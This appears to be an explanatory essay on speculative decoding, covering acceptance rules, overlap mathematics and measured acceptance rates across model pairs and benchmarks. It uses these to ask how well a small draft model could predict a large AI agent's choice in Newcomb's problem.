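# What draft-model acceptance rates in speculative decoding show about small models predicting large ones

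## How speculative decoding works and why it bears on prediction

Speculative decoding makes a large language model produce text faster. A small, fast model guesses the next few words. The large model checks all the guesses at once, keeps those that pass and corrects the first that fails. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias presented the method at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). They reported that it made an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its output. The method is now used across the industry, including in Google Search's AI Overviews.

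The small model is useful only if it can predict the large one. The share of its guesses that the large model accepts determines the speed, so engineers have measured it for many pairs of models and many kinds of text. Those measurements also bear on whether someone could predict what an AI agent will decide without running the agent. The answer depends a good deal on what the small model predicts and how much help it gets.

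### Why a large model is slow, and why checking is cheap

A language model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes a prefix (the prompt and all the text so far) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives the example "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind", which a common tokenizer splits into 12 tokens, so the model has to run 12 times to write it.

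Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the model gives "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30% as the name of the best-known film director, sampling will pick "Quentin" in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and temperature 0 is greedy decoding.

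Each run is slow mainly because the chip has to read all of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) from memory. For a very large model, that can mean reading about a terabyte of data per word. By the 2024 article's estimate, modern chips can do hundreds of arithmetic operations in the time they take to read one byte, while a language model writing text needs only a few per byte. Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused.

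Speculative decoding uses the idle capacity. A model ordinarily cannot work on its fifth token before it has the fourth, because the fourth is part of the prefix. But if something else supplies candidates for the next four tokens, the model can calculate what it would put after the original prefix, after the prefix plus one candidate, after the prefix plus two, and so on, in parallel in a single run. It reads its weights only once for that run. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of checking several tokens as marginal when a server has few requests to handle. On a busy server the idle capacity disappears, and the method can slow generation down.

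The large model, whose output the user wants, is the target model. The small one is the draft model, or drafter.

### One round, step by step

In an invented example, each word is one token and both models decode greedily. Given the prefix "The ferry leaves the", the drafter runs four times and proposes "harbour", "at", "nine" and "every".

The target now runs once on the whole string and computes the most likely next token after "the", "harbour", "at", "nine" and "every". The most likely token after "the" is "harbour", and after "harbour" it is "at", so the first two guesses pass. After "at", however, the most likely token is "noon", so the software replaces "nine" with "noon".

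The software discards the fourth guess, "every". The target's prediction for that position was based on text that read "at nine", and the text now reads "at noon". "Every" might have been a good continuation of "at noon" too, but the software doesn't check. The round ends with "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon", which is three new tokens from one run of the target, and the drafter starts again from there. If all four guesses had passed, the same run would also have supplied a fifth token, the target's top prediction after "every".

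Each round yields at least one token, because the target always contributes one of its own, and it yields more when the target accepts tokens from the drafter. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-parameter target with a 6-million-parameter drafter took 9 runs to generate a 38-token news sentence about the Nikkei share index.

Under greedy decoding, a token passes if and only if the draft and target models have the same top choice at that position, a rule that *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives as a formula. An accepted token is therefore the one the target would have generated on its own.

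Sampling complicates the check because even identical models can draw different tokens. If two identical models each pick a random number from 1 to 100, they match on average once in a hundred tries, so requiring a match would reject nearly every guess. Speculative decoding compares probabilities instead. The software accepts a drafted token if the target gave it at least as much probability as the drafter did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the target's probability divided by the drafter's. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution, so that the finished text follows the target's probabilities exactly. Under this rule, the identical models would accept all of each other's guesses.

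So "accepted" has a weaker meaning under sampling. It means that the drafter's token was an acceptable draw from the target's distribution, though the target might have drawn a different token on its own.

### What the papers count

The acceptance rate is the probability that a drafted token is accepted, given that all the earlier ones in the round were accepted. In the ferry round, the drafter proposed four tokens and two were accepted. The third was rejected, so the fourth, "every", was never validly tested, and the round counts as two acceptances out of three. *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) calculates the rate at position 3 by dividing the number of tokens accepted at position 3 by the number accepted at position 2. One of the measures in Meng (2026), *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, instead divides accepted tokens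 by all drafted tokens, which would make the ferry round two out of four.

Acceptance length is the average number of tokens gained per check, and papers also differ in how they count it. *REAL Loss* (2026) leaves out the token that the target adds itself, so the ferry round has length 2. Abramovich and colleagues include it, as does Meng, so the same round has length 3. Comparing acceptance lengths across papers without checking this can produce an error of a whole token, which is a lot when typical values are small.

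The average number of tokens accepted per round depends on the acceptance rate for each token. Suppose the drafter proposes four tokens at a time, and each has a 0.8 chance of being accepted if the ones before it were. The first token is then accepted with probability 0.8, the second with 0.64, the third with 0.51 and the fourth with 0.41. The average is the sum of these probabilities, about 2.4 accepted tokens per round, or 3.4 including the one the target model adds. Most engineers would be pleased with a rate of 0.8, but all four drafted tokens are accepted less than half the time.

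### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of predictor

Newcomb's problem is the standard philosophical example of a choice that someone has predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. One argument is that you should take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find a million in it, while people who take both nearly always find it empty. The opposing argument is that you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both gets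 you $1,000 more whatever the opaque one holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents this as a conflict between maximising expected utility, with probabilities conditional on the act, and the principle of dominance, which favours an option that does better in every possible state of the world. With these sums, the conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

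A Newcomb-like problem is any choice whose payoff depends on an earlier prediction of that same choice.

Nozick described his predictor by its track record and suggested in passing that it might be a being from another planet. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the whole dispute depends on how the predictor could achieve that record. One kind of predictor uses statistical patterns. It examines you and your history and compares you with other people who have faced the boxes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formally models such a predictor, with inputs like age, sex and education, and perhaps eye movements or neural activity. Neal thinks such a predictor could be good with present technology, but would have to simulate your thoughts to be nearly perfect.

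Neal recommends taking both boxes against a statistical predictor, but only the opaque box against one that simulates you. Neal argues that in the second case you cannot tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes in the box. Defenders of evidential decision theory, which considers what a choice indicates as well as what it causes, would take one box in both cases, so they have less reason to care how the predictor works as long as it is accurate enough.

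Predicting an agent by simulating it is science fiction for human beings but much less so for AI agents. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that one can faithfully simulate an AI agent by running a copy of its underlying computation. If the agent is a language model and the predictor has its weights, the predictor can run the model on the problem and read the answer, though sampling adds some noise because two runs may draw different tokens. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), however, a player gives up some payoff to simulate another, so simulating may not be worthwhile. A predictor may also lack the model's weights.

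Instead of running the agent, the predictor can use a surrogate, a model that takes less compute to run. A draft model is an obvious candidate. It falls somewhere between Neal's two cases, because it is not the agent but does far more than look up how people of a certain age and education tend to choose. Like the target, it processes the same text and produces a continuation token by token.

Speculative decoding as a whole is no substitute for running the target, because the target still has to check every token. It even does more arithmetic than usual, since some of its work is on tokens that are then discarded. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and five tokens drafted per round, decoding is 3.69 times as fast but takes 1.63 times as many arithmetic operations, ignoring the drafter's own time and computation. A predictor willing to run the target this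 much would not need a surrogate. Only the drafter's part of the process applies to Newcomb's problem, where its guess must be used without correction.

### What would a rate of 0.8 tell a predictor?

Every accepted token is, in some sense, a small model's correct prediction of a large one. But an acceptance rate of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that the drafter would predict the target's decision about 80% of the time. That would require evidence that the rate carries over from tokens to decisions, from text already supplied to text not yet written, and from average cases to the one that matters.

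A decision usually depends on many tokens. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it states its choice, and at an acceptance rate of 0.8 per token, the chance of twenty straight acceptances is about 1%. As a measure of whether two models will make the same decision, the 80% is misleadingly high and the 1% misleadingly low. The models can word every sentence differently and still both choose to take only the opaque box. They can also agree on every token except one, where the target writes "one" and the drafter writes "both", and the acceptance rate counts that disagreement the same as a disagreement over a comma.

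The target also corrects the drafter as it goes. When the drafter guessed "nine" and the target preferred "noon", the next round began from "noon", so the mistake did not carry forward. In their wider set of measurements, Leviathan and colleagues scored the drafters on 10,000 tokens that the target had generated. This measures same-prefix agreement, which is how often two models choose the same next token given the target's text so far. A predictor in Newcomb's problem has no such text. It must fill the box before the agent begins to deliberate, and Neal treats this as essential because earlier deliberation could influence the prediction. The predictor needs free-running agreement, where each model writes its own text from the prompt and the two reach the same answer. If the target has already written "so the sensible thing is to leave the thousand dollars and take", almost any drafter can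 finish the sentence, but that doesn't show it could have predicted from the prompt alone that the target would write it.

Finally, an acceptance rate is an average over tokens that vary widely in difficulty. The 2024 article by Leviathan and colleagues gives the example "The square root of 7 is 2.646". A small model can copy the "7" from the question just before it, but it has to calculate or recall "2.646". *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports on nearly 100,000 tokens that a 1-billion-parameter model proposed to a 7-billion-parameter one. The mean probability of acceptance was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum possible for probabilities with that mean. At least three quarters of the tokens therefore had an acceptance probability below 0.25 or above 0.75. Few tokens had a probability near the average, and the average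 doesn't indicate whether a particular word, such as "one" or "both", would be likely to be accepted.

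## What the acceptance rate measures mathematically

Whether a drafted token passes depends on two lists of probabilities for the next token, one from the target and one from the drafter, both calculated from the same prefix. By convention, p(x) is the target's probability for token x and q(x) is the drafter's. Suppose the prefix is "The ferry leaves from the" and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Target, p | Drafter, q |
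| --- | --- | --- |
| harbour | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| pier | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| quay | 0.2 | 0.1 |

This drafter is a good but imperfect model of the target. It gives "harbour" a little too much probability and "quay" too little.

### The acceptance rule

The drafter draws a word x from q. Under the rule of Leviathan and colleagues, the software keeps x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from a new distribution, which it builds by subtracting q from p for every word, setting negative results to zero, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

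In the ferry example, "pier" and "quay" always pass, because the target gives them at least as much probability as the drafter does. "Harbour" passes five times out of six (0.5/0.6). Since the drafter draws "harbour" 60% of the time, the software rejects a word in 0.6 × 1/6 = 10% of cases. Only "quay" has a positive p − q, so it is always the replacement. The finished text therefore matches the target's probabilities, with "harbour" at 0.5, "pier" at 0.3, and "quay" at 0.2 (0.1 from the drafter plus 0.1 from replacements).

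The proof for the general case follows the same steps. A word x can get into the text in two ways:

- The drafter draws x and the software keeps it. This has probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all words gives the total probability of acceptance, a.
- The software rejects the drafter's word, which has probability 1 − a, and then draws x as the replacement. The positive part of p(x) − q(x) is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and over all words these parts also add up to 1 − a. So the rescaling divides by 1 − a, the chance of a rejection multiplies by 1 − a, and the two cancel. This leaves p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

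The two probabilities add up to p(x), as required.

This proof holds however poorly the drafter predicts the target. Leviathan and colleagues point out that even a drafter that chose tokens at random would leave the output distribution intact and speed up decoding by a tiny amount. The guarantee that speculative decoding doesn't change the target's output is therefore no evidence that small models predict large ones, and any such evidence has to come from the acceptance rate.

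### Acceptance as overlap

The acceptance probability at a given prefix is the sum of min(p, q) over all words, here 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. If you drew the two distributions as bar charts and laid one over the other, this would be the area they share. It also equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, here (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The acceptance probability is 1 only if the two distributions are identical and 0 only if no word is possible under both.

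Total variation distance is also the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any next word or set of possible next words. If the acceptance probability after some prefix is 0.9, the drafter's probability for any next word is within 0.1 of the target's. Suppose the target is an agent facing Newcomb's problem that has written "I will take" and gives "one" a probability of 0.7. A drafter with an acceptance probability of 0.9 at that point would give "one" a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The acceptance probability under sampling at a given position is therefore a reasonably good measure of how well the drafter estimates the target's probabilities there, but an average over the text is not.

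The distance is symmetric, so if the large model drafted for the small one on the same prefixes, the acceptance rate would be the same. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which *Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (Mohri, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) uses when stacking several drafters. If model A accepts B's tokens at a rate of 0.9, and B accepts C's at 0.9, A must accept C's at 0.8 or more, provided all the rates come from the same prefixes. Someone who could only test a surrogate on a close relative of the agent would therefore still learn something about the agent itself. This lower bound falls quickly, however, and with two rates of 0.6 it is only 0.2.

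Greedy decoding is a special case of the same formula. Leviathan and colleagues treat it as sampling from an adjusted distribution in which the top token has probability 1 and every other token has 0. The sum of min(p, q) is then 1 if the two models' top tokens match and 0 otherwise, so its average over a text is the share of positions where they match.

Greedy and sampling acceptance can differ widely for the same pair of models. In the ferry example, both models rank "harbour" first, so greedy acceptance is 1, while sampling acceptance is 0.9. If the target instead gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the drafter gives them 0.49 and 0.51, sampling acceptance is 0.98 because the distributions are nearly the same, but greedy acceptance is 0 because the models rank different words first. In this second case, the drafter incorrectly predicts what an agent that decodes greedily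 will do.

### Why 0.9 does not mean right nine times out of ten

Acceptance under sampling is a weaker condition than a correct prediction. The table below shows how much weaker it is in the ferry example. Each row gives the probability of a match under one way of comparing the models, first for the imperfect drafter and then for an exact copy of the target.

| Comparison | Imperfect drafter | Exact copy |
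| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance under the sampling rule | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Separate draws using shared random numbers | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Best single guess at the target's draw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two independent draws | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The bottom row is what most people would probably take "prediction" to mean here. The drafter and the target each draw a word separately, and someone checks whether the words match. Both draw "harbour" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, "pier" with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and "quay" with 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the total probability of a match is 0.41. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding*, call this naive sampling. An engineer could use it to check drafts, since the output would still follow the target's distribution, but it would discard most of the drafter's words.

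The exact copy matches an independent draw from the target less often than the imperfect drafter does, with a probability of 0.38 against 0.41. Putting more probability on the most likely word raises the chance of a match, and the drafter happens to put too much there. The best strategy is to say "harbour" every time, which is right half the time. No drafter can beat 0.5 here without information about the target's random numbers, even if it predicts the target's probabilities perfectly.

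The sampling rule reaches 0.9 by letting the target reuse the drafter's random draw. The software keeps the word the drafter drew unless doing so would make that word too frequent, instead of drawing a separate word from the target and comparing the two. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, describe this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob, who hold different distributions and want to draw the same item as often as possible. If Alice may tell Bob what she drew and what her whole distribution is, they can agree with probability one minus the total variation distance, the most any method can achieve. Speculative decoding is this version of the game, with the drafter as Alice and the target as Bob.

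One consequence is that an accepted token depends partly on the drafter. Daliri and colleagues point out that if an engineer swaps in a new drafter but keeps the same random seed (the number that fixes all the random draws), the target's text can change, even though its distribution stays the same.

They also study a version in which Alice and Bob can't communicate but can see the same random numbers. For each possible word, both see the same random number u between 0 and 1. Alice divides −ln(u) by her probability for the word, Bob divides it by his, and each picks the word with the smallest result. Each still draws from their own distribution, and they usually pick the same word because they share the random numbers. If the total variation distance is D, the probability that they agree is at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), or 0.82 in the ferry example. The exact formula gives 0.87 for that example.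 In their language-generation experiments, this method nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary speculative decoding.

With shared random numbers, a match is a real prediction, because the target would have written the same word whichever drafter was running. A predictor in a Newcomb-like problem could predict the agent's choice this way if it knew the agent's seed in advance. Without the seed, it fills the box before the agent makes its own draw, so its accuracy can't exceed the probability of the agent's most likely option. Acceptance rates measured under sampling overstate what a predictor without the seed could do.

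How much acceptance rates overstate a draft model's ability to predict the target's tokens depends on how certain the target usually is. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, recorded the probabilities that two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, assigned to each next token in their replies to 500 chat prompts. The top token's probability averaged about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.87 in the larger one. If the models sampled from those probabilities, no predictor that had the text so far but not the random seed could guess correctly more often than this on average. The limit matters little for typical tokens, since the median top probability was 0.97 or more. At the least certain 5% of positions, the top probability was below 0.4 in both models, so even a perfect model of the target would guess wrong most of the time.

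### From single tokens to runs

If each guess passes with probability a and the drafter makes g guesses, the expected number of tokens per round, including the target's own, is 1 + a + a² + … + a^g, which simplifies to

(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, the average is 3.69 tokens, which is the source of the speed-up quoted earlier. Lengthening the draft raises the average by less and less, and the average can't exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5 tokens at a rate of 0.8 and 10 at a rate of 0.9.

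The speedup also depends on how long the drafter takes to run. If one run of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of one run of the target, Leviathan and colleagues divide the formula by gc + 1. With one guess per round, the speedup is (1 + a)/(1 + c), so a drafter makes generation faster whenever a is greater than c. A drafter that is wrong 70% of the time but takes only 2% as long to run as the target still makes generation 27% faster, though nobody would rely on it to forecast a decision. The commercial success of speculative decoding is therefore weaker evidence about prediction than it may seem, and the main evidence has to come from the acceptance rates themselves.

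At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the probability that ten guesses in a row pass is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, if acceptances are independent and equally likely at every position. Leviathan and colleagues make the same assumption to derive their formula, and call it a simplifying one.

The assumption matters greatly for long runs. Suppose half of all texts are so predictable that every guess passes, while in the other half each guess passes with probability 0.6. The mean is still 0.8, but a run of ten succeeds every time in the easy texts and 0.6% of the time in the hard ones. Overall, it succeeds about half the time, nearly five times as often as under the assumption. Variation within each text has the opposite effect. If easy and hard tokens strictly alternate, with rates of 1.0 and 0.6, the mean is again 0.8, but every run of ten contains five hard tokens and succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6^5).

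The assumption also affects acceptance rates calculated from acceptance length. In the half-easy, half-hard case, with five guesses per round, the average is 6 tokens per round on the easy texts and 2.38 on the hard ones, or 4.19 overall. For an average of 4.19, the formula gives a rate of about 0.85, but the true mean is 0.8.

Mohri and colleagues tested the independence assumption on a four-layer hierarchy of drafters built around Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They measured the time per token, then replaced the real acceptance check with one that accepted tokens at random, at the same average rate but independently of one another. The time per token barely changed, from 0.04382 to 0.04375 seconds. They concluded that the assumption was not too strong for their purposes, which seems fair for predicting speed.

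A speed test with short drafts reveals little about long runs. With one guess per round, the expected number of tokens is 1 + a, where a is the acceptance rate, whether or not acceptances are independent. With two or three guesses, dependence has only a small effect. In the Gemma 2 hierarchies that Mohri and colleagues found fastest in their main experiments, each drafter passed on only one or two tokens at a time. Speed under such conditions would depend little on how acceptances cluster, even though that clustering determines whether a run of a hundred tokens is accepted.

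Leviathan and colleagues' measured speedups sometimes differed from their formula's predictions. For one summarisation setup, the formula predicted that decoding would be 2.4 times as fast, and they measured 3.1 times. For one translation setup, it predicted 2.5 times and they measured 1.7. They attribute the larger discrepancies partly to differences in how they had optimised the software and partly to the independence assumption, but the timings alone don't show how much each contributed.

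### How close the drafter has to be under greedy decoding

Greedy acceptance at a single position is all or nothing, so it is useful to know how much the drafter's probabilities can differ from the target's before the two models disagree on the most likely token. Sharma gives this limit exactly for one fixed prefix at a time. It depends mainly on the target's margin, the gap between its most likely and second most likely tokens.

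Sharma measures the difference between the models by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over tokens, weighted by the target's probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. Engineers usually train drafters to minimise KL divergence, although acceptance under sampling depends on total variation distance. *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this mismatch and notes that training directly on total variation distance has not consistently worked better, and has sometimes worked worse.

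The smallest change that removes the top token's clear lead in the target's distribution is to move probability from it to the runner-up until the two are level, leaving the other probabilities unchanged. In the ferry example, this means lowering "harbour" from 0.5 to 0.4 and raising "pier" from 0.3 to 0.4. Sharma calls the KL divergence of that change, about 0.025, a certificate. Any drafter whose divergence from the target is below 0.025 must have "harbour" as its top choice. A drafter above the threshold may still agree with the target. The one in the example has a divergence of about 0.047 but also puts "harbour" first, because its errors don't raise another token level with "harbour".

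In general, if the top two probabilities are p₀ and p₁, the certificate is

p₀ ln(2p₀/(p₀ + p₁)) + p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₀ + p₁)).

In a choice between two options, the certificate depends heavily on how certain the target agent is. If the target gives "one" a probability of 0.95 and "both" 0.05, the certificate is about 0.49. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the certificate is about 0.005, a hundred times smaller. A crude surrogate is therefore sure to predict the first agent's more likely option, but even an extremely close one could get the second agent's wrong. The certificate cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Above that divergence, agreement is not guaranteed even when the target is almost certain, because a drafter could give half its probability to the target's most likely token and half to a rival.

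Sharma calculated certificates for every position in the Qwen3 replies. The median was 0.56 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger, not far below the ceiling. At the 5th percentile, they were 0.006 and 0.007. Most tokens are therefore easy to predict even for a drafter that fits poorly, while a small minority are nearly tied and require an almost perfect fit. Sharma measured only target models here, so these figures show how much error a drafter could make and still predict the token, not how much error real drafters make.

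Sharma also derived guaranteed run lengths from the certificates. If a drafter's divergence stayed below 0.01 at every position, runs from a random starting point in the smaller model's text would last at least 12 tokens on average. With a limit of 0.3, which Sharma considers more realistic, the guarantee falls to 2.9. Sharma notes that guaranteed lengths of about 2 to 5 are consistent with the run lengths in many speculative decoding papers. The similarity is suggestive at best, because the guarantee covers the worst possible drafter within the limit and actual drafters should do better.

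### Looser rules and higher rates

Many practical systems accept tokens that the strict rules would reject. This raises the acceptance rate without changing either model, so any reported rate has to be interpreted together with the acceptance rule used.

Under sampling, Leviathan and colleagues describe a lenience setting l, between 0 and 1, which multiplies q(x) before the comparison with p(x). The setting guarantees that no token appears more than 1/l times as often as it would under the target model. In one of their translation tests, lowering l from 1 to 0.1 raised the acceptance rate from 0.62 to 0.84. In the ferry example, setting l to 0.5 is enough to make every guess pass, so the acceptance rate is 1 and the output follows the drafter's probabilities instead of the target's.

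Under greedy decoding, Sharma analyses several relaxed rules. An additive rule accepts any token whose target probability is within a margin t of the top token's. A multiplicative rule, which NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software uses, accepts any token whose target probability is more than a set fraction of the top token's. The Medusa system accepts any token whose target probability is above a threshold, which falls as the target's probabilities become more spread out. With the settings Sharma tested, the Medusa threshold in the ferry example would be about 0.03, so "harbour", "pier" and "quay" would all pass.

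Loosening the acceptance rule can greatly increase run length. For the smaller Qwen3 model, with the drafter's divergence limited to 0.3, the guaranteed average run is 2.9 tokens under strict greedy decoding, 3.6 under the additive rule with t = 0.3, and 45 under the Medusa rule. Sharma warns that accepting nearly everything may harm the quality of the text. It also makes the acceptance rate a worse measure of how well the drafter predicts the target. Suppose the target assigns a probability of 0.55 to "one" and 0.45 to "both". An additive rule with t = 0.2 would count either word as a success.

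Drafting several candidates at once raises acceptance without changing the output. In the simplest version, the drafter proposes its top m tokens at each position, and the target model accepts the draft if its own top token is among them. With m = 2, the median certificate for the smaller Qwen3 model rises from 0.56 to 0.96. Yang and colleagues used a similar method with sampling and found that acceptance rates rose with the number of candidates until levelling off above about 32. This is a real gain for an engineer, though it requires extra computation. It doesn't help to forecast a choice between two boxes, because a method that gets two guesses can name both and always be right.

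## Measured acceptance rates by model size, task and temperature

A very small drafter often gives the largest speedup, so many published acceptance rates are for targets tens or hundreds of times the drafter's size. Leviathan and colleagues measured an early set in 2022. Their models are long out of date, but they tested drafters of several sizes on the same targets, along with some very crude predictors that make a useful baseline.

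One target, T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, translated English into German in one test and summarised news articles in another. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, held conversations. The last target, a GPT-like model with only 97 million parameters, wrote text without a prompt. The neural drafters were smaller models of the same type as their targets, with no special training to imitate them.

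| Target and task | Drafter | Greedy | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-XXL, translation | Bigram table | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| T5-XXL, translation | T5-small (77M) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| T5-XXL, translation | T5-base (250M) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| T5-XXL, translation | T5-large (800M) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| T5-XXL, summarisation | Bigram table | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| T5-XXL, summarisation | T5-small (77M) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
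| T5-XXL, summarisation | T5-base (250M) | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| T5-XXL, summarisation | T5-large (800M) | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | LaMDA 100M | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | LaMDA 2B | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | LaMDA 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-like, free text | Bigram table | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GPT-like, free text | GPT-like (6M) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A bigram table records how often each token follows each other token. It proposes the next token from the last one alone, without using the English sentence that T5-XXL is translating, yet its proposal matches T5-XXL's token one time in five. Even a unigram table, which proposes the same token every time under greedy decoding, matches 8% of the time on translation and 13% on summarisation.

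The bigram table can hold very little information about T5-XXL in particular. It agrees with the target because both follow common patterns in German, and some of T5-small's agreement presumably has the same cause. Measured from the bigram table's 0.20 instead of from zero, T5-small covers about 70% of the distance to perfect agreement on translation and a little over half on summarisation. Knowing the language helps much less with predicting a decision. "I will take" can be followed by "one" or "both" in good English, so a predictor can't use its knowledge of English to determine which word the target is more likely to produce.

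### What a larger drafter gains

LaMDA 8B has 80 times as many parameters as LaMDA 100M, and its greedy acceptance rate is 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the smaller model. That is about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Among the T5 drafters, T5-large is roughly ten times the size of T5-small, and its greedy acceptance rate is 7 points higher on translation and 9 points higher on summarisation. Under sampling, the difference on summarisation is only 3 points.

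If the LaMDA trend continued, a drafter as large as LaMDA would reach an acceptance rate of about 0.84, while an exact copy would reach 1, apart from numerical noise. Either acceptance rises sharply near the target's size, or a separately trained model of the same size would still disagree with LaMDA on many tokens. Leviathan and colleagues did not test this, but the second seems more likely because two separately trained models differ in more than size. If so, putting more compute into its surrogate would not be enough for a predictor to close the remaining gap, and it would need something closer to the agent's own weights.

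The size ratio between draft and target models predicts acceptance rates poorly across model families. The 6-million-parameter drafter and LaMDA 8B are both about one-sixteenth or one-seventeenth the size of their targets, but their acceptance rates are 0.88 and 0.75, respectively.

Engineers have little reason to test larger draft models. On greedy translation, T5-small had the lowest acceptance rate of the three neural drafters but the highest speedup, 3.4 times against 1.7 for T5-large, because it runs much faster. Someone who needed only a single prediction of the large model's output could use a much larger draft model than someone who wants fast text, but speed tests include few draft models that large.

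*Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) compares Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters as drafters for Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 1. The drafters proposed trees, in which several possible continuations branch from each point, so the accepted lengths can't be converted into the per-token rates above. Zeng and Zanette tested the models on Spec-Bench and SPEED-Bench. Spec-Bench, introduced in *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), has 80 prompts for each of six tasks, such as translation and question answering. SPEED-Bench, by Abramovich and colleagues, is newer and more varied.

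Moving from the 1B drafter to the 8B one raised the acceptance length from 5.41 to 7.18 on Spec-Bench, but only from 4.13 to 4.37 on SPEED-Bench, which has more varied prompts. The benefit of a larger drafter therefore depends heavily on the prompts.

Sampling software can generate its random numbers in advance, so Zeng and Zanette let the drafting procedure see them. The procedure then favoured branches that the coming draw was likely to select. On SPEED-Bench this raised the 1B drafter's acceptance length from 4.13 to 5.78, a much larger gain than switching to the 8B drafter gave. Part of the gain may come from two settings that their method also adjusts for each pair of models. Still, when an agent samples, knowing the random seed may help a predictor more than having a better surrogate.

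### Measurements on current models

Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Speculative Decoding* (2026), tested the method in vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to serve language models. Most earlier evaluations used research prototypes that handled one request at a time. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, with drafters proposing three tokens per round. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B accepted around 76% of the tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama drafter, and Qwen3-8B accepted around 81% of those from Qwen3-0.6B. The 2026 preprint, which has the same title, gives 75% for the Llama pair.

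It is unclear how Liu and colleagues calculated the 76% and 81%. In another of their experiments, also with three drafted tokens per round, they report an acceptance rate of 0.415 and an average of 2.25 tokens per round. Those figures are consistent only if they divided the accepted tokens by all drafted tokens. If they calculated the 76% and 81% the same way, the usual conditional acceptance rates would be about 0.87 and 0.90.

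Abramovich and colleagues found lower agreement with the same 1B Llama drafter and a slightly later 70B target. Their benchmark, SPEED-Bench, has 80 prompts in each of 11 categories. They drew the prompts from 18 public datasets and chose ones that differed as much as possible in meaning. About 80% of the prompts in mathematics, coding, science and the humanities are hard. Abramovich and colleagues had found Spec-Bench too narrow because its coding and reasoning categories contain only ten prompts each and its multilingual prompts all ask for German-to-English translation.

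The table gives their acceptance lengths under greedy decoding for selected categories. The drafters proposed three tokens at a time, and each length includes the target's own token, so it can range from 1 to 4. The last column is for a method that copies from earlier text and uses no drafter model.

| Category | Llama 1B for 70B | Qwen3 0.6B for 235B | Copying, for Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
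| Coding | 2.72 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Multilingual | 2.59 | 2.87 | 1.91 |
| Reasoning | 2.46 | 2.51 | 1.34 |
| Writing | 2.45 | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| Mathematics | 2.43 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| Question answering | 2.35 | 2.28 | 1.21 |
| Humanities | 2.30 | 2.32 | 1.39 |
| Roleplay | 2.14 | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| Mean of all 11 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 1.41 |

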